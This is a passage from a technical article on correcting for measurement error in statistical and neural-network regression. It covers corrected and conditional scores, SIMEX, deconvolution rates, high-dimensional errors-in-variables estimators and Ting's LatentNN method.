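For a straight line, this is the same as dividing the slope by the attenuation factor. In the quadratic example, it gives the correct coefficients of 1 and 1, and the only error is 0.5 in the constant. In the logistic example, replacing w with 0.5w doubles the fitted slope from 0.75 to 1.50, which is still below the true slope of 2 because the replacement corrects the average of the true input but ignores its scatter.

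The calibration also has to suit the people in the study. If an analyst estimates an attenuation factor of 0.5 in a uniform group and applies it to a more varied one whose correct factor is 0.75, the corrected slope in a linear model will be 50% too large. The standard method also assumes that repeated readings are equally noisy. *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* (2021) drops this assumption and recommends estimating a separate noise variance for each reading where possible.

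### Conditional and corrected scores

Two other methods remove the asymptotic bias completely if their assumptions hold. Both work on the score, which is the slope of a data point's log-likelihood (the log of the probability the model assigns to it) with respect to a parameter. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the scores add up to zero. When the inputs are exact, the score averages zero at the true parameters, so the estimates converge to them. Noise in the inputs makes that average nonzero, and the estimates converge to other values.

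Stefanski and Carroll (1987), in *Conditional scores and optimal scores for generalized linear measurement-error models*, found scores that still average zero when the noise is normal. They extended their own earlier result for logistic regression to a family of models that also includes linear and Poisson regression. (Poisson regression is a model for counts.) In the logistic case with known noise variance v, the method combines each point's record and output into

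D = w + vβy.

An output of 1 is itself evidence that the true input was high if β is positive, and D adds this evidence to the record. To see why this particular sum is useful, multiply the probability of y by the normal density of w. The true input x then multiplies the data only through the term x(w + vβy)/v, so the data contain no information about x beyond D. Among points with the same D, the probability that y = 1 is

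L(a + βD − β²v/2),

which does not involve x at all. The analyst looks for a and β such that the gaps between the outputs and these probabilities add up to zero, both as they stand and after multiplying each gap by its D. A computer has to search for the solution because D depends on β.

This conditional score works for any distribution of the true inputs, whereas regression calibration requires at least a model for their average at each record. But the conditional score needs normal noise with a known variance, and its equations can have more than one solution.

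Nakamura (1990), in *Corrected score function for errors-in-variables models*, took a different route. He looked for a function of the recorded data that, averaged over the noise, equals the score the analyst would have had with the true inputs. For a straight line through the origin, the true score is proportional to x(y − βx). Putting w in place of x gives w(y − βw), whose average over the noise is x(y − βx) − βv. Adding βv therefore restores the true score:

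w(y − βw) + βv.

Setting the sum of the corrected scores to zero gives β = Σwy / (Σw² − nv) for n points, which is the old correction of subtracting the noise variance. For an exponential curve, the noise multiplies exp(βx) by exp(β²v/2) on average, so the corrected score includes a factor that cancels exp(β²v/2).

Stefanski showed in 1989 that no corrected score exists for logistic regression with normal noise. Averaging a function over normal noise makes it so smooth that it extends to all complex numbers without becoming infinite. The logistic function L(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) becomes infinite at t = πi, where its denominator is zero, so no function of the noisy measurement w can average to the logistic score.

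There are ways around this. Buzas and Stefanski (1996), in *A note on corrected-score estimation*, applied the method to logistic regression for rare events, where the curve is nearly exponential. Zucker, Gorfine and colleagues, in *A Regularization Corrected Score Method for Nonlinear Regression Models with Covariate Error*, solve the equation for the corrected score approximately, and their method covers ordinary logistic regression. If the noisy input has only a few possible values, such as smoker and non-smoker, an exact corrected score exists. *Addressing Confounding and Continuous Exposure Measurement Error Using Corrected Score Functions* (2024) extended corrected scores to estimates of causal effects, such as a population's average response to each dose.

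### Adding noise in order to remove it

SIMEX, short for simulation-extrapolation, needs less algebra. Cook and Stefanski (1994), in *Simulation-Extrapolation Estimation in Parametric Measurement Error Models*, proposed making the noise worse on purpose, observing how the estimate changes, and following the trend back to zero noise. The steps are:

1. Fit the model to the recorded data.
2. Add computer-generated noise with z times the original noise variance, refit, and average the estimates over many repetitions.
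3. Do this for several values of z.
4. Fit a curve to the estimates as a function of z and extend it to z = −1.

*Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026) gives the total noise variance as (1 + z) times the original, so z = −1 corresponds to no noise. The analyst cannot generate noise with negative variance and so has to extrapolate to z = −1. One simulation in the 2024 work on cause and effect used 100 repetitions at each of z = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, followed by a quadratic extrapolation.

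Suppose the true slope of a straight line is 1, the true inputs have variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.5. The recorded data give a slope of 1/1.5 = 0.667. Adding one further unit of the noise variance gives 1/2 = 0.5, and adding two gives 1/2.5 = 0.4. The quadratic through these three slopes reaches

3 × 0.667 − 3 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.90

at z = −1. This removes 70% of the bias. The correct curve is a ratio, 2/(3 + z), which gives exactly 1.00. Its reciprocals are 1.5, 2 and 2.5, so they fall on a straight line, and one step back along that line is 1.

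The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts of noise, always with z = 0, 1 and 2.

| Noise variance | Uncorrected slope | Straight-line extrapolation | Quadratic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

When the noise is small, the choice of curve hardly matters. *Measurement Error in Nutritional Epidemiology* (2020) reports that straight-line extrapolation leaves a bias proportional to the square of the noise variance, and favors the quadratic. SIMEX is consistent only if the analyst knows the noise variance and extrapolates along the right curve. That curve is known for a straight-line model with one input, but *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) points out that it must be estimated in most other settings. Using a ratio in every setting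 is also difficult. The RDocumentation page for a SIMEX package in R warns that fitting Cook and Stefanski's nonlinear curve, which is a ratio, is numerically unstable, and advises against it.

The table roughly compares the corrections for logistic regression, using the approximation from the start of this section. It assumes normal inputs with variance 1, normal noise with variance 0.5 and unlimited data.

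| True logistic slope | Uncorrected | Regression calibration | SIMEX with a quadratic | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.62 | 1.57 | 2.00 |

The conditional score does best here because its assumptions hold exactly. Regression calibration is nearly as good for the weaker effect and much easier to explain to a doctor. SIMEX does worst in both rows, but it needs only a program that fits the uncorrected model, so analysts can apply it to models for which nobody has derived a score.

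Stefanski and Cook (1993), in *Simulation-Extrapolation*, gave SIMEX theoretical support and likened it to the jackknife, which recomputes an estimate with some observations left out to judge its bias. SIMEX is also closely linked to corrected scores. The square of an imaginary number is negative, so adding imaginary noise to w is equivalent to adding noise with variance −v, and this reaches z = −1 without extrapolation. For example, if Z is a standard normal variable and i is the square root of −1, then the average of (w + i√v Z)² over Z is w² − v, which is an unbiased estimate of x². This approach fails for the logistic curve for the same reason that the exact corrected score does. *Parametric Modeling in the Presence of Measurement Error* develops a simulated version of Nakamura's method and notes its close relation to SIMEX.

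Later work has relaxed some of SIMEX's requirements. *Nonparametric simulation extrapolation for measurement error models* (2021) drops the assumption that the noise is normal. *Extrapolation Estimation for Parametric Regression with Normal Measurement Error* (2021) keeps the normality assumption but replaces the simulated noise with exact averages, which saves much computing time. For flexible curves, the 2026 work on flexible modelling describes a pointwise version that extrapolates the curve's height separately at each input.

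SIMEX is still difficult to use with several noisy variables, because the analyst has to generate noise with the right correlations and find a suitable curve for extrapolation. The 2026 work on outcomes and covariates reports that no SIMEX software was readily available for its example about weight gain in pregnancy, which has up to 18 noisy inputs and a noisy output.

### Curves of unknown shape

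All these examples assume that the analyst knows the form of the curve and needs to estimate only a few parameters. If the curve can have any smooth shape, noise reduces the accuracy of the estimate far more.

The distribution of the recorded inputs is a blurred version of the distribution of the true ones. Deconvolution tries to undo the blur with a Fourier transform, which splits a curve into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies describe its broad shape and high frequencies its fine detail. At each frequency, the transform of the recorded distribution equals the transform of the true distribution times that of the noise, so an analyst who knows the noise distribution can divide by its transform. The same division recovers the product of the unknown regression curve and the density of the true inputs, and dividing this product by the density gives the regression curve.

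But the data are finite, so the transform of the recorded inputs contains random error, and the division magnifies it. For normal noise with variance 1, the division multiplies the error at frequency t by exp(t²/2), which is 7 at t = 2, about 3,000 at t = 4 and about 66 million at t = 6. Before the division, the error shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of data points, so the magnified error is larger than the signal once exp(t²/2) exceeds √n. By this rough estimate, 8,000 points are enough to reach frequency 3, while frequency 6 would take about 4 × 10¹⁵.

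Fan and Truong (1993), in *Nonparametric Regression with Errors-in-Variables*, showed that the faster the noise's transform approaches zero, the more slowly the estimated curve can converge. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than normal noise, has a transform that falls only as a power of the frequency, and the curve's error shrinks as a power of n. The transform of normal noise falls faster, and the error shrinks only as a power of log n. The next table applies these results to a curve with two derivatives.

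| Input noise | Error of the estimated curve shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | n^(−2/5) | about 6 times as much |
| Laplace | n^(−2/9) | about 23 times as much |
| Normal | 1/log n | the square of the original number |

With normally distributed noise, a study with 10,000 people would need 100 million to halve its error. Fan and Truong also proved that no estimator can converge faster than theirs. The unknown curve is identifiable, but no realistic amount of data would be enough to estimate its fine detail.

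Knowing the curve's form avoids this problem because the analyst no longer needs to recover fine detail from the data. A quadratic, for example, has three coefficients, and a few averages determine them. Subtracting v from the average of w² gives an estimate of the average of x², and similar subtractions correct the averages of x³, x⁴, xy and x²y. None of these corrections divides by a tiny number, so the errors in the estimates shrink as 1/√n.

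Taupin (2001), in *Semi-parametric Estimation in the Nonlinear Structural Errors-in-Variables Model*, built a consistent estimator of the parameters of a curve of known form and found that its error generally shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. The estimator reaches the 1/√n rate for some especially smooth curves, including polynomials and exponentials. The conditional score also reaches this rate for logistic regression, because the logistic model specifies the whole distribution of the output and not just its average.

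Classical deconvolution also assumes that the analyst knows the full noise distribution. In *Nonparametric Regression Estimation*, Delaigle and Meister say this is often unrealistic in practice. They develop an estimator for data in which some records are noisier than others, and discuss ways to estimate the noise distribution from repeated measurements.

### More inputs than observations

A geneticist may measure 10,000 genes in 100 patients. Even with perfect measurements, infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the data exactly. Estimation therefore requires a further assumption, usually sparsity, which means that only a small number k of the p coefficients are nonzero.

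The standard method for sparse models is the Lasso. It minimises the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to ‖β‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The related Dantzig selector minimises ‖β‖₁ while keeping the residuals almost uncorrelated with every input.

Rosenbaum and Tsybakov (2008), in *Sparse recovery under matrix uncertainty*, showed that even small noise in the inputs makes the Lasso and the Dantzig selector very unstable at picking out the non-zero coefficients. The residuals from the true coefficients contain the input noise, so they can be too strongly correlated with the recorded inputs to satisfy the Dantzig selector's constraint, which then excludes the true coefficients.

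Their remedy, the matrix uncertainty selector, loosens the limit. If no entry in the table of inputs is wrong by more than δ, the noise changes a prediction by at most δ‖β‖₁. The selector therefore allows correlations of up to (1 + δ)δ‖β‖₁ + ε, where ε covers the output noise. If the true inputs have an average square of 1, the estimate b satisfies

‖b − β‖₂ ≤ (4√k / κ²) × [2(2 + δ)δ‖β‖₁ + 2ε].

Here ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and κ measures how well the data separate different sparse sets of coefficients.

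This bound holds for any input errors smaller than δ, random or not, but it does not shrink to zero as the data grow. For example, with five coefficients equal to 1 and input errors of at most 0.01, and ignoring output noise, the bound is about 1.8 even in the best case, κ = 1. Setting all the coefficients to zero would give an estimation error of 2.2. The actual error may be far smaller than the bound.

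A better correction is possible if the noise is random and the analyst can estimate its variances. The noise variance inflates the sum of squares of each recorded input, as it does in a straight-line fit. In *Improved Matrix Uncertainty Selector*, Rosenbaum and Tsybakov (2011) subtract this inflation before checking the correlations. The error bound of this compensated selector shrinks as 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. The method also handles missing entries. The analyst fills the gaps with zeros, scales up the remaining entries to compensate, and treats the result as a noisy input whose noise variance can be estimated from the data.

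**When subtraction breaks the fit.** The same correction in the Lasso causes a new problem. Least squares minimises a quadratic function of the coefficients,

½ βᵀGβ − gᵀβ,

where G contains the average products of the inputs with one another and g their average products with the output. With exact inputs, this function is convex. It is shaped like a bowl, possibly with a flat valley, so a program that keeps going downhill will reach the lowest point. The natural correction replaces G by the average products of the recorded inputs minus the noise covariance matrix.

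With one observation and two inputs, both recorded as 1, every entry of the uncorrected G is 1. Subtracting a noise variance of 0.5 from the diagonal gives

G = [0.5, 1; 1, 0.5],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Now try the coefficients (t, −t). They predict zero for this observation whatever t is, so gᵀβ = 0, and the function equals −t²/2. It falls without limit as t grows, and the Lasso's penalty cannot stop it because the penalty grows only in proportion to t. The single observation contains no information about the difference between the two coefficients, but the correction subtracts noise from that direction anyway.

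This always happens when the number of inputs, p, exceeds the number of observations, n, and the noise has the same variance v in every input. Loh and Wainwright (2011) point out in *High-dimensional regression with noisy and missing data* that at least p − n directions are flat before the subtraction and curve downwards after it, with curvature −v.

Loh and Wainwright kept the corrected function but considered only coefficients with ‖β‖₁ below a limit. They proved that a simple downhill search quickly approaches a small neighbourhood containing all the best solutions, even though the function could have many separate low points. This works because the function curves upwards in sparse directions if n is large enough compared with k log p, and the directions in which it curves downwards spread over many coefficients at once. In their simulations, searches from ten random starting points converged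 to the same place.

If neither the inputs nor the noise have tails much heavier than a normal distribution's, the error is with high probability at most a constant times

[σw(σu + σe) / λ] × ‖β‖₂ × √(k log p / n).

The symbols σw, σu and σe measure the spread of the recorded inputs, the input noise and the output noise, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the true inputs' covariance matrix. This eigenvalue is close to zero if some inputs nearly duplicate others. Because p appears only through its logarithm, increasing the number of inputs from a thousand to a million doubles the data needed for the same bound, with all else equal. Simulations with 128, 256 and 512 inputs agreed with this scaling.

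**Repairing the function.** The limit on ‖β‖₁ is hard to choose in practice. It has to be large enough to admit the true coefficients, which the analyst doesn't know, but the theory fails if it is too large. Datta and Zou (2015), in *CoCoLasso for High-dimensional Error-in-variables Regression*, avoid the limit by replacing the corrected G with the nearest matrix that has no negative eigenvalues, measuring distance by the largest change to any entry. In the example above, this matrix has 0.75 in every entry. The function is then flat along (t, −t) instead of sloping downward, so adding the penalty makes it rise, and any program for the ordinary Lasso can solve the problem.

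The replacement costs little accuracy. The matrix for the true inputs has no negative eigenvalues either, so the nearest such matrix is at least as close to the corrected G as the true one is. Its distance from the truth is therefore at most twice that of the corrected G. Datta and Zou prove that

‖b − β‖₂ ≤ C × (penalty weight) × √k / Ω,

where C is a constant and Ω plays a role similar to that of λ. This has the same form as the bound for the Lasso with clean data. The proof needs a penalty weight of at least the order of k√(log p / n), however, so the guaranteed error grows faster with the number of non-zero coefficients than Loh and Wainwright's.

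Datta and Zou also show when their method finds the correct sign of every coefficient, including the zeros. The irrelevant inputs must not be too predictable from the relevant ones, and each non-zero coefficient must be large compared with k√(log p / n). More input noise raises this threshold, so the method misses weak effects first.

They found a similar bias in cross-validation, the usual way to choose the penalty weight. The analyst fits the model to part of the data and picks the weight that best predicts the rest. If the held-out inputs are noisy, this favours coefficients that predict well from noisy inputs over the true coefficients. Their version also applies the repaired matrix to the held-out data.

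Other researchers have since built on both approaches. Datta and Zou mention estimators that use conic programming, a more demanding kind of convex optimisation. One of these estimators achieves the smallest possible worst-case error. *Simulation-Selection-Extrapolation* (2018) adapts SIMEX to sparse models by adding a step that selects the relevant inputs. *Linear Shrinkage Convexification of Penalized Linear Regression With Missing Data* (2024) makes the problem convex by linear shrinkage, which averages a badly behaved matrix with a well-behaved one.

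Estimating the noise covariance matrix is still the main practical obstacle. Loh and Wainwright, Datta and Zou, and the high-dimensional version of SIMEX all start by assuming that the matrix is known. Datta and Zou say it is unclear how to estimate it from a single dataset. Repeated measurements can provide an estimate, as they do for a single input. Loh and Wainwright proved that their error bound still holds if the estimate comes from a separate sample of pure noise as large as the dataset.

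## 1995 to 2026: neural networks trained on noisy inputs

While statisticians worked out how to remove the effects of input noise, engineers added noise on purpose when training neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs as close as possible to those in the data. A large network can fit even the random scatter in a small dataset, and then it predicts new data badly. Adding fresh noise to every input on each pass through the data makes it harder for the network to fit individual points exactly.

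### Noise as a penalty

For a linear model, the effect is easy to calculate. Let x be the list of inputs at one data point, β the list of coefficients and u the added noise, which has variance σ² in each input and is independent from one input to the next. The squared error is

(y − β·x − β·u)²,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. Averaging over the noise removes the cross term and turns (β·u)² into σ² times the sum of the squared coefficients, so the average error is

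(y − β·x)² + σ²‖β‖².

Training on noisy copies is therefore a form of ridge regression, but the shrinkage towards zero does not weaken with more data, because each data point adds another σ²‖β‖² to the penalty. This shrinkage is ordinary attenuation, since independent noise added to the true inputs is classical noise.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the result to networks. For a network f with one input and a small amount of noise,

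f(x + u) ≈ f(x) + u f′(x) + ½u² f″(x).

Subtracting y, squaring and averaging over the noise gives, up to terms in σ²,

(f(x) − y)² + σ² f′(x)² + σ² (f(x) − y) f″(x).

The last term has no lower bound, and its second derivatives take a lot of computation. Bishop showed that the term is negligible at the minimum. The best function differs from the average output at each x by an amount of order σ², so f(x) − y also averages to order σ², and the term multiplies this by another σ². The remaining penalty is σ² times the average squared slope of the network, summed over the inputs if there are several. For a linear model, this is the ridge penalty again.

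An engineer can therefore minimise the penalised error directly instead of adding noise. This can save computing time, because a network trained with noise needs many more passes through the data to average over the noise, as Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) pointed out in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*.

The equivalence holds only for small noise. Suppose y = x², the inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is a quadratic. With noise of variance 0.1, training on noisy inputs reduces the coefficient of x² from 1 to 0.826, and Bishop's penalty reduces it to 0.833. With noise of variance 1, the coefficients are 0.25 and 0.33, respectively.

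Shrinkage of this kind is useful when data is scarce. Suppose the true slope is 0.5 and a small sample gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.5, and therefore a mean squared error of 0.25. Halving the estimate creates a bias of 0.25 but halves the standard error, so the mean squared error falls to 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. With 100 times as much data, the standard error of the unbiased estimate is only 0.05. The halved estimate has a mean squared error of about 0.063, compared with 0.0025 for the unbiased one.

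An engineer who adds noise to the inputs can reduce it as the dataset grows, but the noise in old measurements is fixed. Van Gorp, Schoukens and Pintelon rejected adding noise altogether in a 1998 conference paper titled *Adding Input Noise to Increase the Generalization of Neural Networks is a Bad Idea*.

### What an uncorrected network learns

With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network trained on squared error learns the average output at each recorded input. Classical noise flattens this average, so the network learns a flattened curve, and making the network more flexible does not correct it.

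A single weight in a neural network seldom has a meaning of its own, so it is a poor place to look for bias. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged, just as different values of a and b gave the same line in the model y = abx. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, also changes nothing, and 64 units can be arranged in about 10⁸⁹ orders. The individual weights are therefore not identifiable, even if the function they compute is.

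In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2026), the astronomer Yuan-Sen Ting measured the bias in the predictions instead. Ting fed noisy test inputs to a trained network and fitted a line to its predictions as a function of the true outputs. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too close to the average. If the model is a straight line with one input, this prediction slope equals the attenuation factor.

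The first experiment used the relation y = 2x, with 1,000 training inputs spread evenly between −5 and 5. Ting trained a network with two layers of 64 ReLU units, which has more than 4,000 weights. The prediction slope was about 0.9 when the noise had a third of the inputs' standard deviation, 0.5 when the standard deviations were equal, and 0.1 when the noise was about three times as large. Least squares gave the same results. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, did not change the slope at any strength. (Ting defines the signal-to-noise ratio with standard deviations, so a ratio of 3 corresponds to 9 in the earlier sections, while a ratio of 1 means the same in both.)

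Input noise obscures curved relationships more than straight-line ones. Song and Hong (2026), in *Recovering Nonlinear Functions of Latent Variables*, split a function of a normally distributed input into a straight-line component, a quadratic component and so on. If noise leaves a fraction ρ of the variance of the straight-line component, it leaves ρ² of the quadratic and ρᵏ of the component of order k. When ρ = 0.82, a network trained on the noisy inputs can recover only 67% of the variance of the quadratic component.

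This rule agrees with another of Ting's experiments, in which the true function was x³ and the noise had half the standard deviation of the inputs, so ρ was 0.8. For normal inputs of variance 1, the straight-line component of x³ accounts for 60% of the variance and the cubic component for 40%. The rule gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8³ = 0.68, and Ting measured a prediction slope of about 0.65.

In neural networks, too, noise in one input changes the apparent effect of another. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes simulations in which a network estimates the effect of an image while controlling for another variable. As the sample size grew from 400 to 25,600, the bias shrank if the control variable was exact but levelled off if it was noisy, and more noise left more bias. The variance of the estimates hardly changed, so the spread between repeated runs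 would not have revealed the bias.

The network can still converge to the true function if the noise shrinks as data accumulates. Kohler and Mehnert (2009), in *Analysis of the rate of convergence of least squares neural network regression*, proved this without assuming that the input errors are independent or average zero. They limited how steep the network could be, so that a small error in an input could cause only a small error in the output. For sufficiently smooth functions, the squared error of the estimate then shrinks at about the usual rate of 1/√n if the average input error is at most of order n^(−3/4). Increasing n from 1,000 data points to a million lowers this limit by a factor of about 180. Taking more measurements does not make an instrument more accurate, so the result is mainly useful when input errors are already tiny. Kohler and Mehnert remark that the errors cannot be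 removed if nothing is known about them.

### Cleaning the inputs while fitting the network

In the mid-1990s, Andreas Weigend, Hans Georg Zimmermann and Ralph Neuneier proposed changing the recorded inputs during training. They called the method Clearning, a combination of "cleaning" and "learning". Zimmermann and Neuneier, in *The Observer-Observation Dilemma in Neuro-Forecasting*, give its error for one data point as

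½[(f(z) − y)² + (z − w)²],

where w is the recorded input and z the cleaned one. The computer stores a correction z − w for every training input, starting at zero. At each step, it changes the correction in the direction that improves the prediction, and also shrinks it slightly towards zero.

The two squares have equal weight, so the method assumes that the inputs and outputs are equally noisy in whatever units the analyst chose. If f is a straight line, minimising the sum of these errors gives Adcock's 1878 line, which minimises perpendicular distances.

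Zimmermann and Neuneier saw a serious disadvantage in the method. Cleaning an input requires the output, which is unknown for new data, so the network learns from clean inputs but has to predict from noisy ones. They tried to reduce this difference by training on cleaned inputs with added noise, which they drew from the corrections of other data points.

They tested the combined approach on six-month forecasts of German bonds, with 39 input variables and training data from 1974 to 1991. Over the following 53 months, the network predicted the direction of the return correctly 81% of the time, compared with 66% for a conventionally trained network, and a simple trading rule earned 8.5% a year instead of 4.5%. But 53 months contain fewer than nine separate six-month periods, and the new approach changed several parts of the training at once. The test also measured only forecasts and profits,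 so it does not show whether cleaning brought the network closer to the true relation.

Bayesian methods account for uncertainty about each true input instead of choosing one cleaned value. Wright (1998), in *Neural network regression with input uncertainty*, treated the true inputs as hidden variables and used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many combinations of network weights and true inputs in proportion to their probability given the data. Averaging the network's output over these draws estimates the curve for noise-free inputs. Small, symmetric noise adds a term to the usual error bar, because uncertainty in an input makes the output uncertain by about that amount times the slope of the curve.

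Cornford, Wright and colleagues (2000), in *Neural network modelling with input uncertainty*, applied the same method to an artificial sine wave and to satellite radar measurements used to predict winds at sea. Both required a model of the noise process.

Van Gorp, Schoukens and Pintelon (2000), in *Learning neural networks with noisy inputs using the errors-in-variables approach*, proposed a cost function based on an errors-in-variables model. They reported that training with it fitted curves better than ordinary least-squares training but took more computing time.

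Networks later became too large for most analysts to sample all their weights. Martin, Elster and Faller therefore used variational inference in *Errors-in-Variables for Deep Learning* (2023), which approximates the full Bayesian answer with a simpler distribution. They found that allowing for input noise made the networks' predictions more uncertain and could significantly improve image classification. A biased function can still classify images well, so this improvement does not show that the method removed the asymptotic bias. *Error-in-variables modelling for operator learning* (2022) proposes a correction for networks whose inputs are whole functions, such as the forces acting along a beam.

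### LatentNN

Ting released LatentNN in December 2025 and revised the paper in March 2026. Like Clearning, the method gives every training input an adjustable copy, but it also takes account of the sizes of the two kinds of noise. For one input, it minimises

Σ (y − f(z))² / var(e) + Σ (w − z)² / var(u),

where the sums run over the training points, z is the adjustable copy of the recorded input w, and var(e) and var(u) are the variances of the output and input noise. The first sum is small if the network predicts the outputs well from the copies, and the second if the copies stay close to the records. With several inputs, the second sum also runs over the inputs. If f is a straight line, the method reduces to Deming regression.

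Suppose, for example, that the network currently computes 2x, both noise variances are 1, and a data point has a recorded input of 3 and an output of 4. The output suggests that the true input was 2. The loss is (4 − 6)² = 4 if the copy stays at 3 and (3 − 2)² = 1 if it moves to 2. The loss is lowest when the copy is at 2.2, where it equals 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8.

The training has four steps:

1. Create a copy of every input and set it equal to the recorded value.
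2. Calculate how the loss changes with each network weight and each copy.
3. Adjust the weights and the copies together, applying weight decay only to the weights.
4. Repeat until the loss settles, then discard the copies and keep the network.

The second sum already keeps the copies near the records, so they need no weight decay, but the network does. A network flexible enough to pass through every recorded point would make both sums zero without moving any copies, and it would have fitted the noise. Such a jagged curve generally requires large weights, so weight decay steers training towards smoother curves.

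**Simulated lines.** Ting repeated the test on y = 2x with the same two layers of 64 units and 1,000 training points, using eight random seeds for each setting. With noise as large as the spread of the inputs, LatentNN raised the prediction slope from about 0.5 to about 1. The average slope stayed near 1 at all lower noise levels, whether the outputs were precise or fairly noisy. The standard deviation across seeds was about 0.09 at the highest noise level and 0.01 when the noise was a tenth of the spread. In the test with x³, LatentNN raised the slope from about 0.65 to about 1.

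The correction was less complete with several correlated inputs. Ting made each input a fixed multiple, between 0.2 and 0.4, of one hidden quantity and added independent noise to each. With three inputs and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the slope rose only from 0.2 to 0.7. Ting concludes that correction is harder with a few inputs than with one or many, because a few inputs complicate the problem without adding much redundancy.

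The noise levels in this comparison differ, however. Ting's formula for the attenuation uses the ratio of the noise to the hidden quantity, so at a ratio of 1 the noise has 2.5 to 5 times the spread of the recorded inputs' true values. The next table uses the formula, which the standard networks followed closely, to show the attenuation before the correction.

| Inputs | Signal-to-noise ratio | Slope without correction | Slope with LatentNN |
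|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.9 |

When the uncorrected slope is about 0.5, LatentNN does as well with three inputs as with ten. The poor result with three inputs may therefore be due more to the amount of noise than to the number of inputs.

**Simulated stars.** Astronomers often train networks on stars whose chemical composition a precise survey has measured, then apply the networks to noisier spectra from other surveys. A spectrum records a star's brightness at many wavelengths, and dips in it reveal the elements present. Ting generated artificial spectra of stars with metal content from 1% to 100% of the Sun's, and trained networks to predict the logarithm of that content from the brightness at 3, 10 or 30 neighbouring wavelengths.

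With 10 wavelengths and 10% errors in brightness, an ordinary network had a prediction slope of about 0.5. It would estimate that a star with 1% of the Sun's metal content has roughly 3%, so an old star from the outskirts of the galaxy could be misclassified as a disk star. LatentNN had slopes of at least about 0.95 with 10 or 30 wavelengths at every noise level. With 3 wavelengths and 10% errors, it raised the slope from 0.2 to 0.5.

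### What the copies cannot fix

LatentNN requires the variances of both the input noise and the output noise. Ting notes that underestimating the input noise leaves some of the bias uncorrected and that overestimating it can cause overcorrection. The output variance should also include any natural scatter around the curve, as in Deming regression, but Ting's formulation assumes that all the scatter is measurement error.

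The number of unknowns also grows with the sample. For 50,000 stars and 100 wavelengths, LatentNN estimates five million copies in addition to the network's weights. A modern graphics processor can store them easily, but each copy depends mainly on a single star's data, so adding stars doesn't make the existing copies accurate. Statisticians call such unknowns incidental parameters. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott pointed out in 1948 that estimating them along with the parameters of interest can leave a bias that doesn't vanish as the sample grows.

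Suppose an analyst takes two blood-pressure readings from each of many patients, with noise of variance 1, and estimates every patient's true pressure and the noise variance together by maximum likelihood. The estimate of each true pressure is the average of that patient's two readings. This average lies closer to the readings than the true pressure does, so the estimated noise variance approaches 0.5 instead of 1 as the number of patients grows. Ting suggests adding an extra noise term and optimising it with everything else if the variances are uncertain, but this could underestimate the noise for the same reason.

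Deming regression works because the estimated slope of a straight line converges to the true value if the noise ratio is correct, but a fitted curve may not converge to the true curve. Suppose the true points lie on a circle of radius 2 around a known centre, and noise of variance 1 disturbs both coordinates. Fitting the true points and the radius together amounts to setting the radius equal to the average distance of the recorded points from the centre. This average approaches 2.27, because noise along the circle moves a point outside it in either direction. Joint fitting can displace other curves towards the outside of their bends in the same way. Most of Ting's artificial tests used linear relations, where this problem does not arise. The cubic function and the spectra are better tests, but a prediction slope near 1 does not prove that the whole curve is right, because doubling the distance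 of every prediction from the average would also raise a slope of 0.5 to 1, whatever the shape of the curve.

The comparison somewhat favours LatentNN because Ting chose its weight decay using the prediction slope, which is also the measure of success. Ting picked the LatentNN setting with the highest slope on 200 validation points, but picked the standard network's setting by lowest prediction error. Ting calculated the final results on separate data, and the advantage was probably small in these tests. In the one-input test with noise half as large as the spread of the inputs, LatentNN's slope stayed between 0.94 and 0.98 when the weight decay changed by a factor of 1,000, and no setting corrected the standard network's bias.

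On real data, the choice is harder because the analyst does not know the true outputs. Noise in the recorded outputs lowers the measured prediction slope. If the noise is a third as large as the spread of the outputs, a perfect slope of 1 is measured as 0.9. An analyst who tunes the network until the measured slope reaches 1 will then overcorrect. When the true outputs are unknown, Ting recommends checking that neither sum in the loss dominates, which is only a rough guide.

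All published tests use simulated data with independent normal noise of known size. In real spectra, errors at neighbouring wavelengths are often correlated, partly because astronomers subtract the light of the sky. Ting gives a version of the loss for correlated noise but does not test it, and says work on real surveys is under way.

As with a straight-line fit, the uncorrected network predicts better than LatentNN from inputs as noisy as the training inputs, even though LatentNN has a higher prediction slope. But an astronomer who wants to know how composition depends on the spectrum needs the true function.

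Song and Hong's method keeps these two aims separate. The true inputs in their work are psychological traits, each measured by several questions in a questionnaire. The correlations between the answers provide an estimate of the noise, as repeated blood-pressure readings do. The method draws several sets of plausible trait values from the distribution implied by the answers and outcomes, trains networks on each set, and averages the results. The draws preserve the full spread of the true traits, whereas single best guesses from the answers are too close together.

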